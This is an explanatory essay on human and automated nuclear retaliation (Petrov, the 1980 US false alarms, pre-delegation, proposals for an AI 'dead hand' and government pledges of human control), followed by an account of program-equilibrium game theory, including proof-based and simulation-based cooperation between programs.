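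In a post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig argues that Petrov decided correctly but did not literally save the world. The computer automatically sent its alarm up the chain of command, so Petrov could not have kept it from his superiors. At least three more command centres would have assessed it: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the error. If they had all missed it, the most drastic result would have been a preliminary command.

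Podvig still thinks Petrov deserves the praise. The satellites' designers were particularly proud that computers judged the launches instead of people, so it took courage to insist that the computer was wrong. Petrov also had no way of knowing what would happen if he confirmed the alarm.

The computer had classified the signals as launches, but Petrov also asked whether an American attack would involve only five missiles. A designer could program a computer to ignore attacks of five missiles or fewer, but an enemy who learned the rule could attack with five. A person can judge the number in light of everything else they know at the time.

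If false readings met all three of Perimeter's conditions, an officer in the bunker would lack most of the signs that persuaded Petrov his alarm was false. Petrov could look for confirmation from radar and call his superiors, whereas the bunker crew would launch only after losing contact with their superiors and seeing evidence of nuclear explosions. The crew could still consider whether there had been one explosion or hundreds, or listen for a message on a channel that the equipment does not monitor.

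### When people follow the checklist

Petrov's case also involves only one night and one unusually independent officer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2023) examines a less flattering example. Four American command centres could see warnings of a missile attack. NORAD, the air defence command, received data from every satellite and radar and sent its analysis to the other three, at the Pentagon, a backup site in Maryland and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers. To check the circuits, NORAD's computer constantly sent messages with a space for the number of incoming missiles. In late May 1980, a faulty 47-cent chip began putting the digit 2 in that space at random. On 28 May, the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and NORAD began a technical investigation.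 The first serious incident came in the early hours of 3 June.

Podvig's reconstruction, from official accounts that do not always agree, runs as follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | The Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 missiles launched from submarines, then 200 |
| 2:27 | Its duty controller orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
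| 2:29 | The display has cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | The display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command centres |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the conference to a higher level of alert |
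| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |

At one point a display indicated that 220 missiles had already landed. According to a report to the Senate, every command post was convinced by then that the data were wrong, but the duty officer still escalated. The report said the escalation was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous and sees no reason why the officers could not have stopped much earlier. Their checklists had no entry for "I don't trust this thing", and they apparently did not feel free to go beyond the checklists.

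The fault came back three days later, after NORAD had returned its computers to the same configuration to try to reproduce it. The Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines, and it stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the other centres had agreed there was no attack.

Podvig concludes that having a person involved "does not really guarantee anything". People who expect an attack at any minute write procedures that reflect that expectation, and it also affects their judgment when they depart from the procedures. The officers had satellite and radar data showing no attack, but they still gave weight to a display of meaningless numbers.

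The incidents are worrying, but they are weak evidence that an officer would launch missiles as readily as a switch would. Starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse and protects the bomber if the warning is real, so following the checklist was not foolish the first time. Nobody brought in the president. The officers might have resisted much more if the next step had been to fire. But most of the Soviet commanders ignored the preliminary command, even though that step was also reversible. People in similar positions evidently behave quite differently, and none of these cases involved an officer who had to decide whether to launch after apparent nuclear explosions.

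### How much doubt is useful

An officer can be worth having without being as perceptive as Petrov. Suppose the chance that a retaliation system has a false trigger is 0.5 per cent a year, and the chance of a real attack is 0.1 per cent a year. The owner's expected yearly loss, measured in the attack game's points, depends on who or what responds to the trigger.

| What responds | Launches after a false trigger | Launches after a real attack | Owner's expected loss |
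|---|---:|---:|---:|
| An automatic circuit | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| An officer who always follows the checklist | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| An officer who refuses half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 0.35 |
| An officer who can partly tell the difference | 10% | 70% | 0.15 |

The officer who always obeys adds nothing, as Podvig suggests. The officer who refuses at random recognises mistakes no better but still prevents half of them, much like Schelling's fractional threat. The officer who can partly distinguish real attacks from false alarms does best, despite failing to answer three real attacks in ten.

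These refusals would weaken deterrence only slightly. An attacker who expects retaliation half the time still expects to lose 45 points by attacking, and one who expects it seven times in ten expects to lose 67. Removing the officer would help to deter only an attacker who thought the officer had less than a 1 in 11 chance of launching. Belyakov may have worried about such an attacker, but it is hard to see why the Americans would have been so confident that an unknown Soviet officer would refuse out of conscience.

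The bigger difficulty is that armed forces select and train launch crews to obey. The better this training works, the more the crew behaves like the automatic circuit. A government could therefore keep a person in the bunker and truthfully call its system semi-automatic, yet get very little protection from mistakes.

### Where the warning becomes an order

Podvig thinks people should worry instead about automation at an earlier stage, when officers judge the warning data and leaders issue the preliminary command. Computers already do part of this work. In the Soviet system, an alarm with enough signs of an attack might go straight to the top of the command system without anyone confirming it, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*.

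This argument is sound, but its force depends on what the leaders do next. If they wait for explosions, as Podvig thinks Soviet leaders would have done, a mistaken warning leads at worst to a mistaken preliminary command, and the officer in the bunker remains useful as a later check. If they launch on warning, the missiles are launched before Perimeter's three conditions apply. Podvig points out that Russia's published nuclear doctrine has mentioned this option since 2020, allowing nuclear use after reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. A 2024 amendment added the massed launch of other air and space weapons. He suspects this may be meant mainly to make attackers uncertain, and expects the basic procedures have stayed the same.

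The June 1980 alarms also suggest how artificial intelligence could make the earlier stage harder. On the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig asks readers to imagine that the officers had seen an assessment from a sophisticated AI program instead of a row of numbers. In 1980 they could call NORAD, whose staff could look at the sensor data and see that nothing was there. A call would be less useful if neither the officers nor NORAD's staff knew how the program had reached its conclusion.

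## American and British plans for retaliation by people

The United States and Britain also had to plan for an attack that killed their leaders. Both relied mainly on pre-delegation, which gives people advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they lose contact with the leaders. An attacker then gains less by destroying the capital, because the order to retaliate can come from elsewhere.

### Eisenhower's instructions

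In the mid-1950s President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions for using nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack, and in late 1959 he approved much broader ones. The National Security Archive, a Washington group that gets official papers declassified, gave the public the first documentary proof of this in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Burr (2001) published the instructions, still partly censored, in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.

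The decision belonged to a few senior officers, including the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could act if an attack left no time to consult the president, or if they could not reach him. Burr lists the attacks that qualified, such as a submarine firing missiles at the United States or a major assault on American forces abroad. The authority ended as soon as a commander could communicate with the president or a successor.

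Other papers describe checks and limits on commanders. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* reproduces an order that required the commander to follow a set procedure for confirming a nuclear attack on the United States. The commander also had to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets, which is impossible with missiles. A 1957 draft, summarised in The President and the Bomb's *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*, limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

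This trigger was in one respect looser than Perimeter's, which requires a nuclear explosion. If Soviet and allied troops had overwhelmed American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower had reservations about this but accepted it, because he did not expect the Soviets to make decisions that would destroy them. He worried about careless wording, though, and kept tightening the text. When one draft seemed to give authority to a local commander, he objected that this "would be getting pretty far out".

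The Soviet Union was not told about any of this. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and he wanted them to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried more about allies, who might try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons or expel American forces if they found out. According to Burr, the first published reference to the instructions may have appeared in 1983. For more than twenty years, then, pre-delegation could deter a decapitation strike only if Soviet leaders guessed that something like it existed.

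### Looking Glass and the command rockets

From February 1961 to July 1990, the Strategic Air Command always had a command post in flight, with a general and a staff aboard. Its code name was Looking Glass because it mirrored the command's underground headquarters in Nebraska. If an attack destroyed the headquarters, the general would take command of the surviving bombers and missiles. From 1967 the aircraft could also launch Minuteman missiles by radio, even if the crews in the launch bunkers were dead.

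The general would have known only what could be learned by radio, such as warnings, reports from other command posts and which posts had stopped answering. The Air Force publicised the flights, so the Soviets knew that destroying the headquarters would not be enough. They could not know what the general might do without a presidential order. Thompson writes that the airborne crews had both the authority and the equipment to retaliate, and that their mission resembled Perimeter's but relied more on people.

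The United States had command rockets before the Soviet Union did. The Emergency Rocket Communications System began in the early 1960s with small rockets in Nebraska. From 1967 to 1991 it used a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. A crew would record a launch order, and during the flight the transmitter would broadcast it to bombers, missile crews and other command posts. By the 1980s, books on nuclear command had described the rockets but not the codes they would send.

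The rockets carried an order that someone with authority had to issue, on whatever evidence they had. The crews who heard it had to check its codes and launch their own weapons, whereas a Perimeter missile can launch others directly. The United States also had sensors that could detect nuclear explosions anywhere in the world. According to Thompson, it never combined them with the rockets into one retaliation system because it feared an accident.

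### Letters in a submarine's safe

Britain keeps at least one of its four nuclear-armed submarines at sea at all times. Each new prime minister writes the same letter by hand to all four commanders, with orders for what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. These "letters of last resort" stay in safes aboard the submarines, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

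The choices reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, joining an allied navy and leaving it to the commander's judgment. The decision therefore belongs to a prime minister who is probably dead or to a commander who may know very little about the war. The crew would first try to establish whether Britain had stopped functioning. The historian Peter Hennessy reports that one of their checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. If it isn't, the submarine can stay hidden and wait days for better evidence.

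An adversary knows that the letters exist but not what is in them. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a submarine survives and a 40 per cent chance that the letter then leads to a launch. It would put the chance of retaliation at 32 per cent and, in the attack game, expect to lose about 25 points if it attacked. This is close to Schelling's fractional threat, except that nobody has announced the odds and the prime minister has already made the choice.

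The secrecy also lets a prime minister deter an attack without being committed to retaliate. One who thinks killing millions in revenge would be wrong can order the commander not to fire, and the adversary will be just as afraid. But if every prime minister were known to reason this way, the adversary would expect no retaliation, and the letters would no longer deter an attack.

### Ellsberg's warning about secret delegation

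Daniel Ellsberg studied nuclear command in the Pacific for RAND around 1960. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls learning that Admiral Harry Felt, the commander there, had a letter from Eisenhower allowing him to launch nuclear weapons if he lost contact with Washington in a crisis. Felt had given similar authority to some of his subordinates. The condition of lost contact was often met, because radio contact between Washington and Hawaii failed for part of almost every day.

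Ellsberg argues that secret delegation has the flaw Dr. Strangelove complains about. Soviet leaders who believed that only the president could order a launch might hope to paralyse the United States by destroying Washington. The attack would instead leave the decision to officers ready to carry out a plan for all-out war, and would kill the people best able to stop them. The public display of the president's nuclear briefcase makes this worse by encouraging the false belief that only the president can order a launch.

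The declassified papers confirm that Eisenhower delegated authority, but the claim that commanders delegated it further depends mostly on Ellsberg's memory, because he lost the nuclear documents he had copied. The claim conflicts with Eisenhower's wish to tell only six or seven people, but it is still plausible, because an admiral whose headquarters might be destroyed has the same reason to delegate as a president.

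Suppose each authorised commander has a 5 per cent chance of surviving an attack on the command system and ordering retaliation, and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of launching by mistake. If these chances are independent, the combined chances are as follows.

| Authorised commanders | Chance that at least one retaliates | Yearly chance of a mistaken launch |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.2% |
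| 6 | 26.5% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 2.0% |

Two commanders are just enough to pass the 1 in 11 threshold, and Eisenhower's six pass it by a reasonable margin. The next fourteen commanders mostly add danger, and they may not add to deterrence if the delegation is secret.

### How people and rules go wrong

A person with delegated authority can exceed it. The fictional general in *Dr. Strangelove* does so deliberately, and Ellsberg found a more ordinary risk at Kunsan, an air base in South Korea. He asked the officer in charge what the pilots would do if they took off with their hydrogen bombs during an alert and then heard nothing more. The officer thought most would come back, but said that if one pilot headed for the target, the others would probably follow.

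A sensor can misread an event or apply a badly written rule, but it has no motive to start a war. Engineers can correct a fault once they find it, and can run a program through thousands of simulated attacks. They learn less from testing commanders, who usually know when they are in an exercise. But every copy of a faulty program makes the same mistake, whereas commanders often disagree, as those in the Soviet missile divisions did when they received a preliminary command by mistake.

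Requiring two people to agree protects well against one who is angry or disloyal. It helps much less when one cause, such as a convincing false alarm, can mislead both people, a weakness it shares with Perimeter's three conditions. It also helps much less when the second person simply follows the first, as at Kunsan. British submarines depend heavily on this kind of protection because their crews can fire without a code from London.

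Delegating the decision to retaliate therefore suits a force that can wait, because its officers have time to judge the evidence. A submarine commander can notice signs that are inconsistent with an attack, but an officer who expects to be dead in ten minutes may do little more than react to a warning, as a sensor would.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States was running out of time to respond to a nuclear attack. They argued that American command systems date from when missiles would have come from deep inside Soviet territory, leaving leaders enough time to react. Newer Russian and Chinese weapons were shortening the warning. These included hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, and cruise missiles that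 are hard to detect. A president might have too little time to learn of an attack, choose a response and send the order.

They proposed an artificial intelligence system that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions leaders had already made. Field (2019) summarised this in *Strangelove redux* as giving AI "control over the launch button" and noted the similarity to the Soviet system. The American version could be more dangerous because it is meant to compensate for shrinking warning times, so it has to act on a warning instead of waiting for explosions.

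O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, accepted that America's adversaries were modernising their arsenals but thought an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". One reason to agree is that a short warning is a serious problem only for a country that has to launch before the first warheads land. The United States can wait because its missile submarines at sea would survive. Another reason is that pre-delegation deals with the risk of an attack killing the president within minutes, and leaves a person to judge the evidence.

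The machine would also have to be very reliable. In the earlier example, the owner of an automatic device benefited only if it misfired in fewer than 0.8 per cent of years. A system that checked its sensors once a minute would make 525,600 checks a year. To stay within the limit, it could wrongly report an attack no more than about once in 66 million checks. Engineers could not confirm that rate with data from real attacks, because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack. They would have to use simulations, and an enemy would try to produce signals that the simulations had left out.

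Leaders in a hurry also make mistakes, and a president with five minutes to decide is a poor safeguard. Lowther and McGiffin could say this in reply, but it is at least as good a reason not to require a decision in five minutes. They argued for the idea again in March 2024 in a second article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

### What governments have promised

American policy has moved the other way. The usual promise is to keep a "human in the loop". The Defense Department defined this in 2012 as requiring a human operator to select and authorise targets. A person "on the loop" can only interrupt a system that otherwise acts alone. The early Perimeter design that launched unless it received a stop order would have had people on the loop.

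The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the promises of seven nuclear-armed states. The wording of these promises differs in important ways.

| Who and when | What they promised |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
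| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| China, November 2025 | Human control of all relevant weapons systems, with people ultimately responsible |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role" |

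The word "informing" extends the American promise to the warnings and advice that a president receives, where Podvig thinks automation is most worrying. A president could keep full control of the decision and still base it on a computer's false report. The joint statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping echoed the 2022 document by the three Western powers, as Saltini and Pan (2024) note in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, but it covers only the decision itself.

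Congress has written a version of the principle into law. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 declares it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. But the section is titled a "Sense of Congress", the usual label for a non-binding opinion, according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter measure in a draft of the 2027 act, a ban on using AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

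International efforts have produced little that is binding. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states to publish policies ensuring that AI in their command systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026) notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the 2023 first draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, which the published version omits.

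The newest promise came from President Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This promise is the broadest because it also covers conventional weapons, which the 2024 statement did not. It is also the vaguest, because being involved in a decision is less than controlling it.

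Voice of America reported that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to columnist Catherine Thorbecke, China's government, in its account, spoke more generally of keeping AI always under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Without a written text, either side could later deny that a particular system breaks the agreement.

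### Why the promises are hard to check

Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether a signal inside a bunker only lights a lamp or triggers a launch directly. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) treats the difficulty of verifying limits on AI as a reason for states to restrain themselves. Inspectors would need access to a nuclear state's most secret equipment, and what they learned could help an enemy disable it. Even then, engineers could change the software after the inspectors left.

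Governments also have not agreed on what they would be checking. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about national positions or about terms such as "human control". Russia has opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it. The objection is convenient for Russia, but it is partly right. A government could switch on a fully automatic system during a crisis and claim that a human had made the decision because a leader switched it on. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) also warns that a leader may make a decision only formally, since leaders under stress tend to trust a machine over their own judgment (automation bias).

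A government that had secretly automated its launch system would probably make the same promise as one that had not. American history gives some reason to doubt such promises. Ellsberg recalls that in the 1964 election campaign, President Lyndon Johnson assured voters that the president alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower's delegation of that authority was essentially still in force, and the public had no way to find out.

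Kimball wants governments to keep the AI programs that analyse warnings physically disconnected from launch systems, and to report regularly to an international group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command. Physical separation is easier to inspect than software. But it would not stop a false warning from reaching the president by telephone, and a government that wanted to cheat could connect the systems later.

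## Programs that read each other's code before acting

Governments cannot easily check each other's launch systems. Game theorists study an idealised case without this difficulty, called a program game. Each player submits a computer program, which reads the code of the other programs and then chooses an action that nobody can change. The study of such games is called open-source game theory, after software whose code anyone may inspect.

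*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each player chooses a program instead of an action, so no player could gain by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

### Cooperation between exact copies

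The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs below.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| A defects | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

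Whatever the other player does, defecting is worth one point more than cooperating. Two players who choose their actions directly therefore both defect and get 0. Tennenholtz lets them submit this program instead:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other player's copy defects and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The program is older than Tennenholtz's paper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, trace it to a 1984 paper by McAfee.

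In the program game, unlike the ordinary game, a player who switches to defecting changes what the other side does, because the other program reads the changed code. A pair of programs that always defect is still an equilibrium, because neither player can influence a program whose action doesn't depend on the code it reads.

### Retaliation and extortion as programs

The two sides in the attack game can also submit programs, with the same payoffs as before. The victim submits this one:

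```
RETALIATE
if the other program attacks:
    retaliate
else:
    hold fire
```

The attacker reads the victim's program before choosing its own. Any program that attacks gets −100 and any that stays at peace gets 0, so staying at peace is the best reply. The victim then gets 0, the most it can get in this game, so it has no reason to change its program either. The two programs are in equilibrium, and the line that retaliates never runs.

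In the ordinary game, the victim decides after the attack whether to retaliate. In the program game, nobody decides at that point, because the rules assume that a submitted program such as RETALIATE will run even if its owner later wants to stop it. They also assume that the attacker can read the program.

Even so, peace is not guaranteed. A program that always attacks and one that always holds fire also form an equilibrium, as those two plans did in the ordinary game.

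Now suppose that one player has a weapon that would destroy both, and the other can hand over any number of points up to 100. The owner of the weapon submits this program:

```
EXTORT
if the other program pays me 5:
    do nothing
else:
    destroy both
```

Paying leaves the program's owner at −5 and refusing leaves its owner at −100, so paying is the best reply. The extortionist gets 5 and cannot do better by switching, because the other program never pays more than 5. This is an equilibrium too, and again the weapon is never used. The extortionist could have demanded 99, since −99 is still better than −100.

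RETALIATE and EXTORT have the same structure. Each sets a condition and imposes a loss of 100 only if the other side fails to meet it. If the other side complies, RETALIATE leaves it with what it already had, while EXTORT takes something from it. People easily recognise this as the difference between defence and robbery because they consider who was entitled to what beforehand, which the payoffs don't include.

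The target can defend itself by submitting a program that never pays. An extortionist who knew this would get −100 by carrying out the threat and 0 by leaving the weapon alone. "Never pay" and "do nothing" therefore also form an equilibrium, in which each player gets 0. But if EXTORT meets "never pay", both players get −100, which can happen when neither sees the other's commitment before making its own.

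### Why the same power supports peace and extortion

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that conditional commitments can support almost any outcome. Each player chooses a commitment device, which then selects the player's action based on the device the other player chose. In one example, a divorcing couple each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards all others. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching.

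The theorem is that every two-player game with finitely many actions has a set of devices with which every feasible and individually rational outcome is an equilibrium, even though the players remain free not to commit. An outcome is feasible if the players could reach it through some combination of actions, possibly chosen by lottery. It is individually rational if each player gets at least its floor, which is the most it can secure when the other player does its worst.

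In the proof, each player's device contains a proposed lottery over outcomes, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action that holds the other player to its floor. If both devices contain the same lottery, they add the two random numbers, drop the whole-number part and use the resulting number to draw an outcome. Neither player can rig the draw, because the other player's random number makes every resulting number equally likely. If the lotteries differ, both devices take their fallback actions. A player therefore gains nothing by proposing a different lottery, since it would get no more than its floor and the agreed lottery gives it at least that much.

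Applied to the three games in this section, the theorem allows the following.

| Game | Floors | Some equilibrium outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 for each player | 2 each, or about 2.67 for one player and 0 for the other |
| Attack game | 0 for the attacker, −90 for the victim | Peace, an unanswered attack, or an even chance of either |
| Extortion game | 0 for the extortionist, −100 for the target | Any payment from 0 to 100 |

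The lopsided outcome in the prisoner's dilemma comes from a lottery in which both players cooperate one time in three and one player exploits the other the rest of the time. The exploited player accepts the lottery because its average payoff is 0, the same as it would get from the alternative, mutual defection.

The floors explain why the same power can keep the peace or extract money. A player's floor depends on how badly the other side can punish it, so a more destructive weapon lowers the floor and adds equilibria that are worse for the threatened player. No threat can push a player below 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. In the extortion game, the weapon's owner can push the target almost to −100 or demand nothing, and the theorem does not favor either outcome.

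It also does not predict which of them will happen. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale takes place only if both sign the same one. They think talking beforehand would usually solve this problem. It would help less with extortion, where one side wants to receive 99 and the other wants to pay nothing. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that research on program games has focused on equilibria and paid little attention to players who fail to coordinate on one.

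### When a harmless difference brings punishment

Tennenholtz's program defects against any program whose text differs from its own, which is a very poor trigger. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment (a note for human readers that the computer ignores) to one of two copies would make them defect against each other, even though they follow the same rule.

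In the prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 2 points when this happens. Each would lose 100 if the programs destroyed both sides whenever the texts differed. Suppose the two sides install ten software updates a year, and each time there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the programs meet when only one side has installed the update. The chance of a false trigger is then about 1 per cent a year. In the earlier example of an automatic retaliation device, the owner benefited only if that chance was below 0.8 per cent.

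Both programs have read the code correctly, but the designer used identical text as a stand-in for peaceful behaviour, and a program with different text can also be peaceful. A more tolerant program could cooperate whenever the texts were similar enough, but deleting one word can turn "hold fire" into "fire". Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study programs that see only a measure of how similar they are. How well such programs work depends heavily on whether the measure captures the differences that matter.

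### Proving what the other program will do

A better trigger depends on what the other program will do. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other. The simplest of them works like this:

```
search for a proof that the other program cooperates with me
if the search finds one:
    cooperate
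else:
    defect
```

This program cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate. A comment in the other program's code makes no difference, because it doesn't change what that program does. Nobody can exploit this program either, because a sound proof system proves only true statements.

When two such programs meet, they cooperate. This is hard to foresee because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science students and academics what the programs would do, and around 95 per cent expected them to defect.

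The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that if a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. The argument, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also sets out, has four steps:

1. If there is a proof of P, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
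2. The proof system can establish step 1 from the programs' code, so it proves "if there is a proof of P, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves P.
4. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

This version assumes that the programs can search for proofs forever. Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which shows that they still cooperate if they consider only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. Nobody yet knows how high the limit has to be in practice, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem. Trying every proof in alphabetical order would take far too long, but Critch and colleagues note that two programs could finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the right proof first.

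Critch and colleagues also study the opposite program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. In the case of retaliation, "cooperate" means "stay at peace" and "defect" means "attack".

| Program | Rule | What two copies do |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by default | Attack unless there is a proof that the other will stay at peace | Both stay at peace |
| Peace by default | Stay at peace unless there is a proof that the other will attack | Both attack |

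The peace-by-default program never attacks a program that was going to stay at peace. But the four steps also work when P is the statement that both programs attack. A proof of P would make both programs attack, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The programs find it and attack each other. This is a false trigger even though every part works correctly, and it resembles the standoff between Schelling's homeowner and burglar.

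The peace-by-default programs attack each other only if they can search through long enough proofs. If the limit on proof length is very low, they find no proof and stay at peace, so in this case understanding each other better makes them fight. Critch and colleagues think the same could happen to institutions that cooperate mainly because they do not understand each other. They advise such institutions to adopt rules like those of the attack-by-default program before opening themselves to inspection.

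In 2022, the outcome of a meeting between the two kinds of program was only a conjecture. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in November 2026 for the proof system they use. Swapping the two actions throughout the attack-by-default program turns it into the peace-by-default program. In their system, the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. The attack-by-default program never stays at peace with an attacker, so it must be the one that attacks. The proof checker Lean verified the result, using about 159,000 lines of code written mostly by AI agents. Peace by default is therefore a bad rule against both its own copies and the attack-by-default program.

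A proof-based program can still punish a program that would have cooperated. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except one opponent, which it tries to identify by proof search. When it meets an attack-by-default program, its search fails and it cooperates. To cooperate in return, the attack-by-default program would have to prove that the search failed, and that proof may exceed its length limit. Whether the proof is too long depends on an unsolved problem in logic. Messy code creates a similar difficulty, because a program gains nothing from good behaviour that other programs cannot verify.

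### Running the other program instead

Modern AI systems are mostly large neural networks, and proofs about their behaviour may be difficult or impossible to find, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Instead of searching for a proof, a program could run the other program and copy whatever it does. But if the other program does the same, each keeps simulating the other and neither ever finishes.

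Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by having the program sometimes cooperate without checking:

```
with a small probability e:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the other program against me and do what it does
```

If e is 1 per cent, two copies of this program go through about 100 levels of simulation on average before one of them cooperates without checking. The copy one level up then cooperates too, and so on back to the start. The two programs therefore always cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates without checking only one time in a hundred. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program defects 99 times in 100. The defector gets an average of 0.03 points, instead of the 2 it could have had by cooperating.

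The program responds only to behaviour, so it ignores harmless differences in code. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld also showed that it cooperates with the proof-based program of Bárász and colleagues. If one designer chooses this program and another chooses the proof-based one, the two programs will therefore not punish each other.

A retaliation program could use the same method, but its unconditional action would have to be peaceful. If it attacked without checking one time in a hundred, every chain of simulations would end in an attack, and two copies would attack each other every time. If it instead held fire without checking one time in a hundred, an attacker would expect

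10 × 0.01 − 100 × 0.99 = −98.9

so the threat would deter almost as well as certain retaliation. This is a mild version of Schelling's fractional threat.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more. The number of simulations nearly doubles at every level, and if each one independently has a 1 per cent chance of stopping, the whole process finishes only about one time in a hundred. Programs can avoid this by sharing a source of random numbers that makes all the simulations at the same level stop together. Cooper and colleagues show that with shared randomness, simulation-based programs can support every feasible outcome that gives each player more than its floor, which again includes extortion. They also prove that such programs cannot support all of these outcomes without shared randomness.

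### When the code is hidden or costly to read

All these results assume that each program can read all of the other's code. If it cannot, a player may be able to replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when each player can do this, the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game, so cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma disappears.

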